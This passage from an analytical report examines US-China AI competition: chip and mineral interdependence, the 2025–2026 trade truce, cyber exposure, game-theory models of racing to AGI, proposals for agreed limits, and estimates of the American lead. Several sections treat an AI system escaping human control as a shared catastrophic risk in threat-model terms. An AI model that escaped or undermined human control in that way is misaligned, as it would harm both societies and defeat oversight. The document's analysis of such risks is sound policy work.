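| Taiwan's factories | Yes | Yes | The United States probably loses more in AI | Yes, although new plants are going up in Arizona |
| Rare earths and other minerals | Yes, especially since 2025 | Yes | The United States loses more at first | Yes, at least 5 years for processing |
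| The Chinese market for chips | Yes | Yes | Disputed | China is already reducing its purchases |

Natalucci and Rebucci trace China's weakness in chips to its reliance on chip design software, which American companies dominate, and on the machines that print the finest circuits, nearly all of which the Dutch company ASML makes. Analysts they cite think China is 5 to 10 years from producing its own equivalents. But cutting China off costs American companies revenue, because China buys between a third and a half of the world's chips.

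China's dependence on American chips is hard to measure. Before the latest American rules, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. A cut-off would also take time to hurt, because installed chips keep working. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* adds that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power AI needs, which weakens any strategy built on withholding it.

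Taiwan is an unusual case because neither rival controls its factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading chips, mainly for American companies. People often call this industry a "silicon shield" that protects the island from invasion. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, prefer "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers interlocked their shields. TSMC cannot operate without Dutch machines, German optics, American software and Japanese chemicals, so if China invaded, the factories it captured would produce nothing. ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable the most advanced machines remotely.

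This is a good reason for China not to invade to take the factories, but China might not mind so much if they stopped working. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an invasion could wipe out the American lead in AI and perhaps give China a decisive advantage, because China has invested in making its own chips. American export controls add to the problem, because the less China can buy from TSMC, the less it has to lose if TSMC shuts down.

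China's strongest leverage is in minerals. In 2024 it mined 60 per cent of the world's rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It also produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

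Analysts disagree about whether these dependences balance. In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that China's mineral leverage weakens with use. High prices make new mines and refineries profitable elsewhere, and a ban also raises costs for China's own magnet makers. Chip controls last longer, in his view, because the technology keeps advancing. When Chinese companies buy the weaker chips that Washington allows, they help pay for the next generation of American chips.

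Camba is probably right about a ten-year contest. In a three-month crisis, though, a car factory without magnets has to stop, while a Chinese AI company can keep using the chips it has. Camba accepts that Beijing's threats in 2025 won a real concession. So China may have the advantage in a short confrontation and the United States in a long one, which makes it easy for both to overestimate their position.

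### The exchange of 2025

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced an extra 34 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. Two days later China matched it and began to require export licences for seven rare earths. By 12 April each side had raised its new tariffs to 125 per cent. The licensing rules caused shortages in the American car industry within weeks. Analysts in NDTV's *Under Cover Of Trade Truce With Trump, China Expands Economic Pressure Toolkit* say this helped bring Trump to the negotiating table. Over the summer the two sides suspended most of the new tariffs and Washington eased some chip controls, but China kept its April licensing rules.

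The conflict over technology peaked that autumn. On 29 September the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a company already on its list, closing a loophole that had given companies such as Huawei access to American technology. On 9 October China responded with its broadest controls so far. They covered five more rare earths, required closer review of exports connected to advanced chips and military AI, and from 1 December were to apply to some goods made outside China. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff.

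Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls until November 2026, and the United States suspended the ownership rule for the same period. Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025) gives the White House's account of the other terms. China would issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and end its investigations of American chip companies. It would also buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year for three years. The United States dropped the 100 per cent tariff and halved a 20 per cent tariff linked to the drug fentanyl.

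Neither government repealed its rules. Natalucci and Rebucci compare this to keeping nuclear warheads on alert while agreeing not to launch them. They argue that if the United States had been dominant, China would have given way or retaliated only symbolically. Instead both sides escalated and then both stopped, as economic MAD predicts.

But both governments used their trade weapons before agreeing to a truce, so deterrence had already failed, in April and again in the autumn. The episode was closer to Schelling's competition in risk-taking, with each side raising the pressure until both preferred to stop. They could risk testing each other's limits this way because a government can withdraw a tariff, unlike a nuclear strike. The truce also covered only trade measures. Neither side made it conditional on the other's progress towards AGI, and the AI race continued.

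### The truce in late 2026

The truce has lasted beyond its original term only through short extensions. On 9 November 2026, China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls to 10 January 2027. On 16 November, just before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, the United States issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computers abroad. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil now need licences to buy advanced American chips.

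China threatened countermeasures, saying the rule broke the two leaders' understanding. It could have retaliated by letting another suspension lapse on 27 November, which would have restored its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Instead, on 24 November it extended that suspension to 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that exporters still need licences and may not sell to the American military. The day after the extension, Washington announced plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

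There is some direct evidence that fear of retaliation has restrained the United States. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* reports that Trump suggested his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on one of Nvidia's customers to avoid a "blow up" with China. The fear only caused a delay, since the administration issued its broader rule anyway. China's patience may have other causes. The Straits Times points out that Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027, and a researcher at China's commerce ministry told the newspaper that Beijing still has "many options".

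One of those options may be AI itself. On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) counts 14 outright bans and 26 licence requirements in the draft. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of any AI model that meets one of three tests:

- Its training took at least 10^26 computing operations. By ChinaTalk's account, no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached this level.
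- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Four Chinese models did.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the draft would ban exports of AI agents designed for defence and of models trained on sensitive national data. The ministry says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. ChinaTalk describes the list as a "toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", which until recently were mostly minerals and batteries. However, the AI controls are a weak threat to the United States for now, because they exempt technology that is already public and American companies have strong models of their own.

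The draft has had a more immediate effect on information. Since 16 October, Chinese companies have had to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, so Beijing knows what is leaving the country. The American rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their users. Both rules create what Farrell and Newman call a panopticon effect. If the United States stopped supplying chips to China, it would also lose much of this information about Chinese AI.

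### Shared exposure to cyberattack

AI also makes both countries vulnerable through their computer networks. In an October 2026 article, *防止一场人工智能世界大战* ("Preventing an AI World War"), Yang and Zhang argue that attack is so much easier than defence that even the country with the best AI will remain exposed. Both governments therefore have a strong interest in not using AI to attack each other's banks, communications and power grids.

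Entanglement gives both sides a further reason for restraint, because an attack on American banks could damage Chinese investments and malicious software can spread back to its makers. In 2017 the Russian armed forces released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, and it also infected the Russian oil company Rosneft. The danger to the attacker is therefore real, but it does not always prevent an attack.

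Cyber vulnerability meets the condition of serious harm better than the condition of visibility. China can publish a list of minerals it might withhold, but if it revealed which American power stations its hackers could shut down, engineers would remove the hackers' access. Each side therefore has to guess how vulnerable it is. Yang and Zhang add that a government may be unable to tell whether an AI-enabled attack was deliberate. It could then retaliate for an accident, or a deliberate attacker could escape blame.

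Proponents of this view cite a precedent for restraint, the 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to support hacking to steal business secrets. Security companies traced far fewer attacks to groups in China afterwards. But the decline had begun before the agreement, and a reorganisation of China's military hackers may explain some of it.

A country could also escape mutual dependence faster in software than in minerals. AI models help defenders find and repair software flaws, and a country that repaired its systems much sooner than its rival would no longer share its rival's exposure. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) treats entanglement as one of several influences on hackers, alongside punishment, denial and norms. That seems a realistic view of how much entanglement restrains them.

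### The lesson of 1914

The best-known objection to this view is the First World War. Britain and Germany were among each other's most important trading partners in 1914. A few years earlier, the English writer Norman Angell had argued that conquest no longer paid, because modern economies were so closely connected that a victor would share the losses. The war happened even though he was largely right about the losses.

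One reply is that dependence reduces the risk of war without removing it. In *Mutually Assured Disruption*, Christensen (2024) thinks interdependence is a major reason East Asia has had no war between states since China invaded Vietnam in 1979, though he admits this is hard to prove. Nuclear weapons and American alliances could also explain much of that peace.

The political scientist Dale Copeland, as summarised by Pham and Scholten, argues that trade encourages peace while leaders expect it to continue. If they expect to lose access to something vital, dependence becomes a reason to fight while they still can. Japan, for example, seized the oil fields of South-East Asia after the United States cut off its oil in 1941.

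By this theory, American chip controls are dangerous because they make Chinese leaders expect less access every year. Pham and Scholten reply that China cannot solve the problem by conquest, as Japan hoped to, because no single territory contains everything needed to make advanced chips. This removes one motive for war, but a country already cut off from the best chips may still see less reason to avoid a war for other aims.

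### The search for substitutes

Each use of an economic weapon also gives the victim a reason to reduce its dependence. In 1973 Richard Nixon restricted American soybean exports, and Japan responded by helping to develop farms in Brazil, which became a major competitor. Nye (2019), in *Global Power and Interdependence in Trump Era*, cites the restrictions as a short-term gain that became a long-term loss. After a dispute with China in 2010 drove up rare-earth prices, Japan invested in other suppliers.

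Both sides are now working to reduce their dependence. The American government has bought stakes in mineral companies and is paying for new refineries. During the first months of the trade truce, China told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects and told chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity at home, according to The Straits Times' *How China has expanded its economic toolkit during its trade truce* (2026).

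Natalucci and Rebucci accept that economic MAD would break down if either country became independent, but they expect this to take several years. Their answer is fairly strong for the next few years, though they admit that a surprise innovation could shorten the period. Pham and Scholten want Washington to slow the process by limiting its controls to military technology and stating the conditions for lifting them. China would then have less reason to pay for complete independence. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) is less worried, arguing that great powers have always found new ways to depend on each other. This is true of trade in general, but a new dependence might not be important enough to act as a deterrent.

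*Superintelligence Strategy* is hard to reconcile with this view. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States and China to leave their AI projects vulnerable to each other, but they also want countries to make advanced chips at home so that they no longer depend on Taiwan. Pham and Scholten warn that if the United States had its own chip factories, it would have less reason to defend Taiwan and less to lose from a conflict.

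The two recommendations are compatible if data centres are the only hostages that matter. Hendrycks and colleagues could also argue that Taiwan is a bad hostage. China may be tempted to start a war because it could deprive the United States of chips by attacking a third party. Domestic chip factories would remove that temptation. They would also let the United States replace damaged computers faster, which would weaken the threat of sabotage that MAIM relies on.

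## The view that shared ruin does not deter and limits must be agreed

Supporters of agreed limits doubt that the shared danger of uncontrolled AI will restrain the United States and China as MAD restrained the superpowers. An AI system that escaped human control could ruin both countries without either government deciding to punish the other, whereas a government has to decide to sabotage a data centre or withhold minerals. But such a system could harm a country that stayed out of the race as badly as the one that built it. A government that expects its rival to race is therefore in danger anyway, and may decide that it might as well try to win.

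### Why retaliation restrains

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, begins with a state that is considering a nuclear first strike. Let V be what the state would gain by disarming its enemy, and π the probability that the strike destroys enough of the enemy's weapons to prevent retaliation. D is the loss from retaliation if the strike fails, and I is the cost of making the attack. On average, attacking brings πV − (1 − π)D − I. Waiting brings 0, because peace continues. The state should therefore attack only if V is greater than

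V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

With I = 10, D = 1,000 and π = 0.1, a first strike must be worth 9,100 to make sense. Doubling D raises this threshold to 18,100. If D stays at 1,000 but a more secure second strike reduces π to 0.05, the threshold is 19,200. In this example, the penalty of mutual destruction discourages a first strike, as MAD's supporters hoped.

The formula assumes that waiting is safe, which is reasonable only if the enemy is also deterred. Deterrence under MAD therefore depends on what each side expects the other to do, as well as on how terrible the war would be.

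### The suicide region

In Tan's AI race, V is the value of AGI to the state that deploys it first, and π is the probability that the system stays under control. If control fails, each state loses D. The first state to deploy still gets πV − (1 − π)D − I. But a state that lets its rival go first now gets −(1 − π)D instead of 0, because it wins nothing and still faces the risk of ruin.

The same expected loss appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π. With the earlier numbers, this threshold is 100, whether D is 1,000 or a million.

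On average, deploying still loses the state more than it gains unless V exceeds 9,100. Tan calls the range between 100 and 9,100 the "suicide region". Within it, a state would rather deploy first than let its rival do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Doubling D leaves the lower limit at 100 and raises the upper limit to 18,100, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the same argument leads to the conclusion that mutually assured destruction has become "merely a baseline condition".

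The paper's main result still holds after correcting two small errors in its formulas. The proof that the region grows with D subtracts the limits in the wrong order, and the stated condition for the region to exist does not follow from the paper's thresholds. If the winner takes everything, any D above zero is enough for the region to exist.

Mistrust can even turn fear of ruin into a reason to race. Suppose a state thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of keeping AGI under control and its rival has a 9 per cent chance. With D at 1,000, going first reduces the expected loss by 10, which covers the whole investment, so the state would race even if the prize were worth nothing to it. Tan calls this reduction the "saviour premium". It grows with D, so the leaders most afraid of a catastrophe could be the keenest to get ahead. He notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified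 building advanced AI by pointing to developers they trust less.

But Tan compares going first with letting the rival go first, and leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. If the prize is worth 1,000, a state gets −810 by deploying first, −900 if its rival does, and 0 if neither does. A state that was sure its rival would hold back would therefore hold back too. If it is unsure, and each state would have an even chance of being first if both tried, it should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 5.3 per cent chance that its rival will. For a prize of 8,000, near the top of the suicide region, the threshold is 78 per cent.

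So the size of the catastrophe has no effect on a state that is certain its rival will deploy, but it matters a great deal to one that thinks restraint is possible. Tan accepts part of this. He expects a state with reliable proof that its rival was years from AGI to slow down and attend to safety, but expects a sprint once AGI seemed close.

### One race, several games

Tan's model also leaves out the danger that a second racer adds. If two states raced, each would have less time to test its systems, which could raise the chance of ruin.

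Let p1 be the risk of ruin if only the rival races, and p2 the risk if both do. When both race, each can expect half of the prize V, and losing the race counts as zero. If the rival is going to race anyway, staying out brings −p1D and joining brings (1 − p2)V/2 − p2D. Joining is better when

(1 − p2)V/2 > (p2 − p1)D

Only the risk that the state's own entry adds counts against racing. With V = 100, p1 = 0.10 and p2 = 0.15, the left side is 42.5 and the right side is 0.05D, so the state does better by racing as long as D is below 850. At D = 850, it can expect to lose 85 whether it joins or not. If joining added no risk, racing would be the better choice however large D was, which is Tan's result. If joining raised the risk to 0.30, the threshold would fall to 175.

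If its rival holds back, a state that races alone gets (1 − p1)V − p1D, or 90 − 0.1D, which is better than the 0 from mutual restraint as long as D is below 900. Together, the two calculations give different kinds of game for different values of D. The table gives the payoffs for one of two identical states.

| Loss from ruin (D) | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race | Game |
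|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 40 | −50 | −32.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 880 | 0 | 2 | −88 | −89.5 | Chicken |
| 1,000 | 0 | −10 | −100 | −107.5 | Holding back is always better |
| 700, with a safer joint programme worth 30 to each | 30 | 20 | −70 | −62.5 | Coordination game |

When D is 500, each state should race whatever the other does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* explains that the only Nash equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection, which here means both states racing. Fear of ruin makes the race more painful in this case but does not prevent it.

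Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. When D is 880, each state would like to race alone but would rather give way than race against a determined rival, so the shared danger is likely to restrain only one of them. Each also has a reason to be the first to commit to racing, for example by starting a huge project that would be embarrassing to cancel.

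In a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, each state does best to match the other's choice to hold back or race. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, but both states prefer restraint. Their main problem is then mistrust, since neither gains by cheating a partner that keeps its word.

Without the joint programme in the last row, a D of 700 would produce a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone would bring 20 and holding back would bring nothing. Rewarding states for restraint can therefore achieve what a larger catastrophe would not. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* argues that people have wrongly carried that game over from nuclear arms races to AI. With these figures, quite modest changes in the risks and rewards could make either side of that argument right.

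### What the published models assume

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates.

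Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B) and a loss of c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than c, and in a coordination game if it is smaller. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The gain is then 0.2 × 80, or 16, so a shared loss of 10 leaves the countries in a prisoner's dilemma, while a shared loss of 20 puts them in a coordination game.

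The RAND model and Tan's agree about a country whose rival has already accelerated, although their conclusions seem to conflict. In the RAND model, that country incurs c whatever it does, so c cancels out and the country should accelerate too. Tan attributes the difference in conclusions to timing, because Abraham and colleagues study countries choosing whether to start a race and he studies a race already under way. A more accurate explanation is that the models make different assumptions about whether a country can expect its rival to hold back.

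Root, also at RAND, models a more hostile choice. In a single round of his game, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. He then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is discouraging because diplomats often hope that dealing with each other over time will build trust. Cooperation becomes possible only in his final version, where shared dangers grow.

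*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents the most hopeful model. In it, the risk of losing control depends on how careful the winner was. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses to work on safety has no such risk but is less likely to win. Pausing therefore makes catastrophe less likely even when the rival races, because the careful state might still win.

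The model measures the cost of losing control, C, against the value of winning safely, which it sets at 1. Suppose two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt about what superintelligence requires. The paper's formulas then give two thresholds:

- If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply once C reaches about 1.59.
- If the rival races, pausing is the better reply once C reaches about 8.86.

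Between these figures, the states are in a coordination game. Above 8.86, each should pause regardless of what the other does. Some intermediate lines of the paper's derivation contain misprints, but its final formulas follow from its payoffs. Both thresholds fall if the loser keeps some of the benefits or if nobody is sure how to build superintelligence.

A large lead can give the two sides different best choices. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of races in which both sides took equal care. If C is 2, the leader should pause whatever its rival does, because it will probably win anyway. The weaker state should race, because cutting corners raises its chance of winning from 10 to about 33 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion". It is a problem for those who want the United States to build a lead and then use it to make time for safety, since a lead large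 enough to allow an American pause could also make China less willing to pause.

| Model | What the risk of ruin depends on | Best reply to a rival that races | When mutual restraint is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan | The first system deployed, whoever deploys it | Race, if V exceeds I/π | Not examined, because the rival's acceleration is the default |
| Abraham and colleagues | Whether either country accelerates | Accelerate, however large the shared cost | When the shared cost exceeds the gain from accelerating alone |
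| Roussel and colleagues | How careful the winner was | Pause, if losing control would be bad enough | At a much lower cost than a pause against a racing rival requires |

It seems more realistic to assume that a developer's care affects the risk than that it makes no difference. But Roussel and colleagues make pausing look unusually attractive, because their pause removes the danger entirely and still lets one of the states build superintelligence and collect the prize. A ban that prevented anyone from building it would offer less. Their thresholds also concern the risk that leaders perceive, and a president who thinks it is 1 per cent will not act on a survey estimate of 15 per cent.

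### The case for agreed limits

The models differ about whether fear can stop a state from joining a race, but in all of them both states would, under some conditions, do better if neither raced. This is the basic case for an agreement. Tan's formula for safety research shows how much a joint delay might help. He assumes that the chance of keeping AGI under control rises with the time spent on research, quickly at first and then more slowly. If that chance were 10 per cent after one year, and each further year removed a tenth of the remaining risk, it would be about 65 per cent after ten years.

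That changes what the two states should want together. Since ruin would strike both, they should count D twice. With the earlier figures, AGI would have to be worth 18,100 to justify the danger after one year of research, but only about 1,090 after ten. Neither state can get this benefit by waiting alone if the other will deploy after a year.

*Against racing to AGI* gives practical reasons to think haste would be dangerous. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use if the race keeps a company from stopping when it finds one. If AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Legislatures and public institutions also adapt slowly, and faster AI progress does little to speed them up. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage similarly warns that racing encourages developers to cut corners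 and risks disaster.

Solving the technical problem of controlling AI would not remove all of these dangers. *Against racing to AGI* lists four others: someone might use obedient AI to seize power, a frightened state might start a preventive war, a series of disruptions might cause societies to collapse, or people might gradually hand over so much authority that they could not recover it. A government that won the race would still face most of them.

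The paper summarises its case in a series of payoff tables. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and holding back alone 0. The dangers of haste reduce the payoff for mutual racing to 1, and doubts about whether the winner could dominate reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3. The benefits of cooperation then raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game.

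The argument depends mostly on its last step. Before it, a state would do equally well by racing or holding back if its rival held back, and better by racing if its rival raced, so racing would still be the safer choice. The numbers only rank the outcomes, and the argument succeeds if cooperation brings benefits that a lone winner could not obtain, which might include joint safety research, common defences against misuse, and a lower risk of war. These benefits are plausible, but governments would have to recognise them to be swayed by them.

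*Against racing to AGI* argues that China is not certain to race, and that an American race could persuade it to start. The paper takes no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. In 2025 it could cite modest government investment and the continued movement of researchers between the two countries as signs that a true race had not begun. That evidence is weaker now that Washington has launched the Genesis Mission and both governments have tightened their controls on AI exports.

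The limits could be broad or narrow. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was wide scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. According to Roussel and colleagues, the institute's polling found that 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

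A narrower agreement might require safety tests and the monitoring of dangerous abilities without setting a ceiling on what AI may do. It would be easier to negotiate but would gain less time. Judging by Abraham and colleagues' model, even this requires each government to believe that haste is dangerous and to know that the other believes it too. Roussel and colleagues think this belief is spreading, citing the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. But these examples are stronger evidence of concern about risk than of willingness to give up an advantage.

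### US-China talks after the September 2026 summit

The United States and China have already agreed on one limit. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to accept because neither government wanted to hand over that decision. In unofficial talks convened by the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University since 2019, American and Chinese experts on AI and security have proposed other limits, including barring AI-enabled weapons from attacking some targets. Such rules would make a military crisis less dangerous, but they would not slow a race to AGI.

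Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports both from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next round was due by November. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

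The incident channel could be valuable if, for example, an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese network by accident, because Washington could explain what had happened before Beijing decided how to respond. But neither government announced a limit on developing AI, and Trump made clear that he did not want one. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at one to two years and said he did not want to open up American AI to China.

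Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. The two statements are compatible, since a government can support human control in general while rejecting any particular restriction.

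The United States and China do not yet use the same name for what they are discussing. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry respected the American wording but called for further discussion of the term. The name would matter little if the talks only concerned incidents, but a treaty limiting superintelligence would have to distinguish it from the ordinary AI that both countries want to sell and use.

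Talk can change the outcome of a coordination game, because each side mainly needs to learn that the other would hold back. The summit gave officials a place to discuss their fears, but Trump's remarks gave Beijing little reason to expect American restraint.

### Whether an agreement could last without enforcement

Many people who accept the danger still doubt that a treaty would help. There is no world government to punish the United States or China for breaking one. Tan thinks voluntary pauses will fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals accepting restraint, but it also supports the sceptics. The convention took effect in 1975 with no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years afterwards.

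The seriousness of the objection depends on which game the states are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma in the earlier table, a state gains 40 by breaking an agreement that its rival keeps, so an unenforced promise would probably fail. Only a penalty can remove the temptation, and it would have to exceed 40 if the rival were sure to detect the violation, or 80 if the chance of detection were one in two.

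In a coordination game, a state needs confidence that its rival will hold back more than it needs a penalty for racing. The confidence required varies greatly with the payoffs. With the joint programme worth 30, a state should hold back if it sees at least a 43 per cent chance that its rival will too. In the RAND example with a shared cost of 20, that chance must be at least 80 per cent. Tan is right that a pause leaves the payoffs unchanged, but a pause can change what each state expects of the other, and in these cases that may be enough for both to hold back. Inspections would help by giving each side evidence that the other was complying.

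*Against racing to AGI* answers the objection by proposing agreements with enforcement. It starts with severe economic sanctions, but admits that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to restrain a great power. MAIM-style sabotage could be another penalty, though it would bring its own dangers.

Rivals can also enforce an agreement themselves by threatening to resume the race. The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years without any outside authority because each side could watch the other's defences and respond in kind. In Abraham and colleagues' model of this threat, each country promises to develop AGI at the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently.

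In the RAND example with a shared cost of 10, cheating is worthwhile if the game is played only once. Suppose instead that the countries choose again in every period until AGI arrives, and that their profits in the meantime do not depend on their pace. A country that cheats gains an advantage only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Otherwise it starts a race in which both lose 10. With these figures, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI arriving in the period when a country first cheats is above 62.5 per cent. The threat of a race, like the pledges in RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, loses force as AGI approaches. It is also weak against a well-hidden project.

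Tan's preferred remedies would change the payoffs directly. He proposes making developers deposit money that they would forfeit if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the deposit would have to be 2D, or 2,000 with the earlier figures, to make a developer as cautious as society would want. His formula assumes that the developer loses the deposit only if the system escapes control, but he writes that the developer would lose it for skipping certification, whatever happened next. If skipping certification always led to forfeiture, a deposit of 1,800 would be enough. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but argues that smaller sums would still discourage recklessness. A government could impose this rule on its own companies, but it is unclear who could impose it on a government.

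His other remedy is to promise the loser a share of the winner's gains. With the earlier figures, that share would have to reach 49.7 per cent to remove both states' reason to deploy too soon. A state that had just gained a decisive advantage might not keep such a promise. Sharing access to advanced AI while both countries were still developing it would require less trust, but Trump ruled that out in September.

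## Would a lead in AI be decisive?

How much a government should risk to reach AGI first depends on what it would gain. A lead in AI would be decisive, letting one state impose its will even on nuclear-armed rivals, only if a small lead grew into a large one, the large lead brought far greater military power, and that power could defeat a nuclear second strike. A country might pull far ahead in AI but lack the factories to exploit its lead, or become able to win any conventional war but still expect to lose several cities in retaliation.

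### The gap in late 2026

Most estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is a reasonable rough guide because the best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a broad index of ability and finds the date a publicly available closed model first reached it. By this method, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

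Part of that figure is time that has passed since Kimi's release. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out. Lags at release are therefore easier to compare. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release in July 2026. If the American lead had been compounding over this period, the lag should have grown, but on this measure it shrank.

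Other tests show a larger gap. *Open-weight models*, a summary of findings by the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. These capabilities matter more to a military rival than most others do. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 sets of tests, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure is probably the better guide, since developers can train their models on public questions.

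The gap may now be widening. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, estimated in September that their capability was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from the same outlet, reported that the lag could reach nine months. American rules had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, and American developers had improved their defences against distillation, in which one company trains its model on another's outputs.

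All these estimates are shorter than the lead of one to two years that Trump claimed in September and that Anthropic wants. But they leave out models that companies have not released. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes three internal Anthropic models that are better than any the public has seen. If an American company keeps a model for four months before releasing it and a Chinese company keeps its own for one month, the real gap is three months longer than the public one.

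### Whether a small lead grows

If AI speeds up AI research, the leader will benefit first, but its rival can speed up too once the rival's models are equally good. The table starts with a rival three months behind and shows the position a year later. It measures capability in months of progress at the original pace, and the lag in time is how long ago the leader had the rival's current capability.

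| What happens during the year | Gap in capability | Lag in time |
|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 3 months | 3 months |
| The leader doubles its pace and the rival does the same three months later | 6 months | 3 months |
| The leader becomes ten times faster and the rival does the same three months later | 30 months | 3 months |
| The leader doubles its pace and the rival never does | 15 months | 7.5 months |

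Raschka measures the lag in time, and a lag can stay the same length while the gap in capability grows tenfold. A steady three-month lag is therefore reassuring only if AI research does not speed up much.

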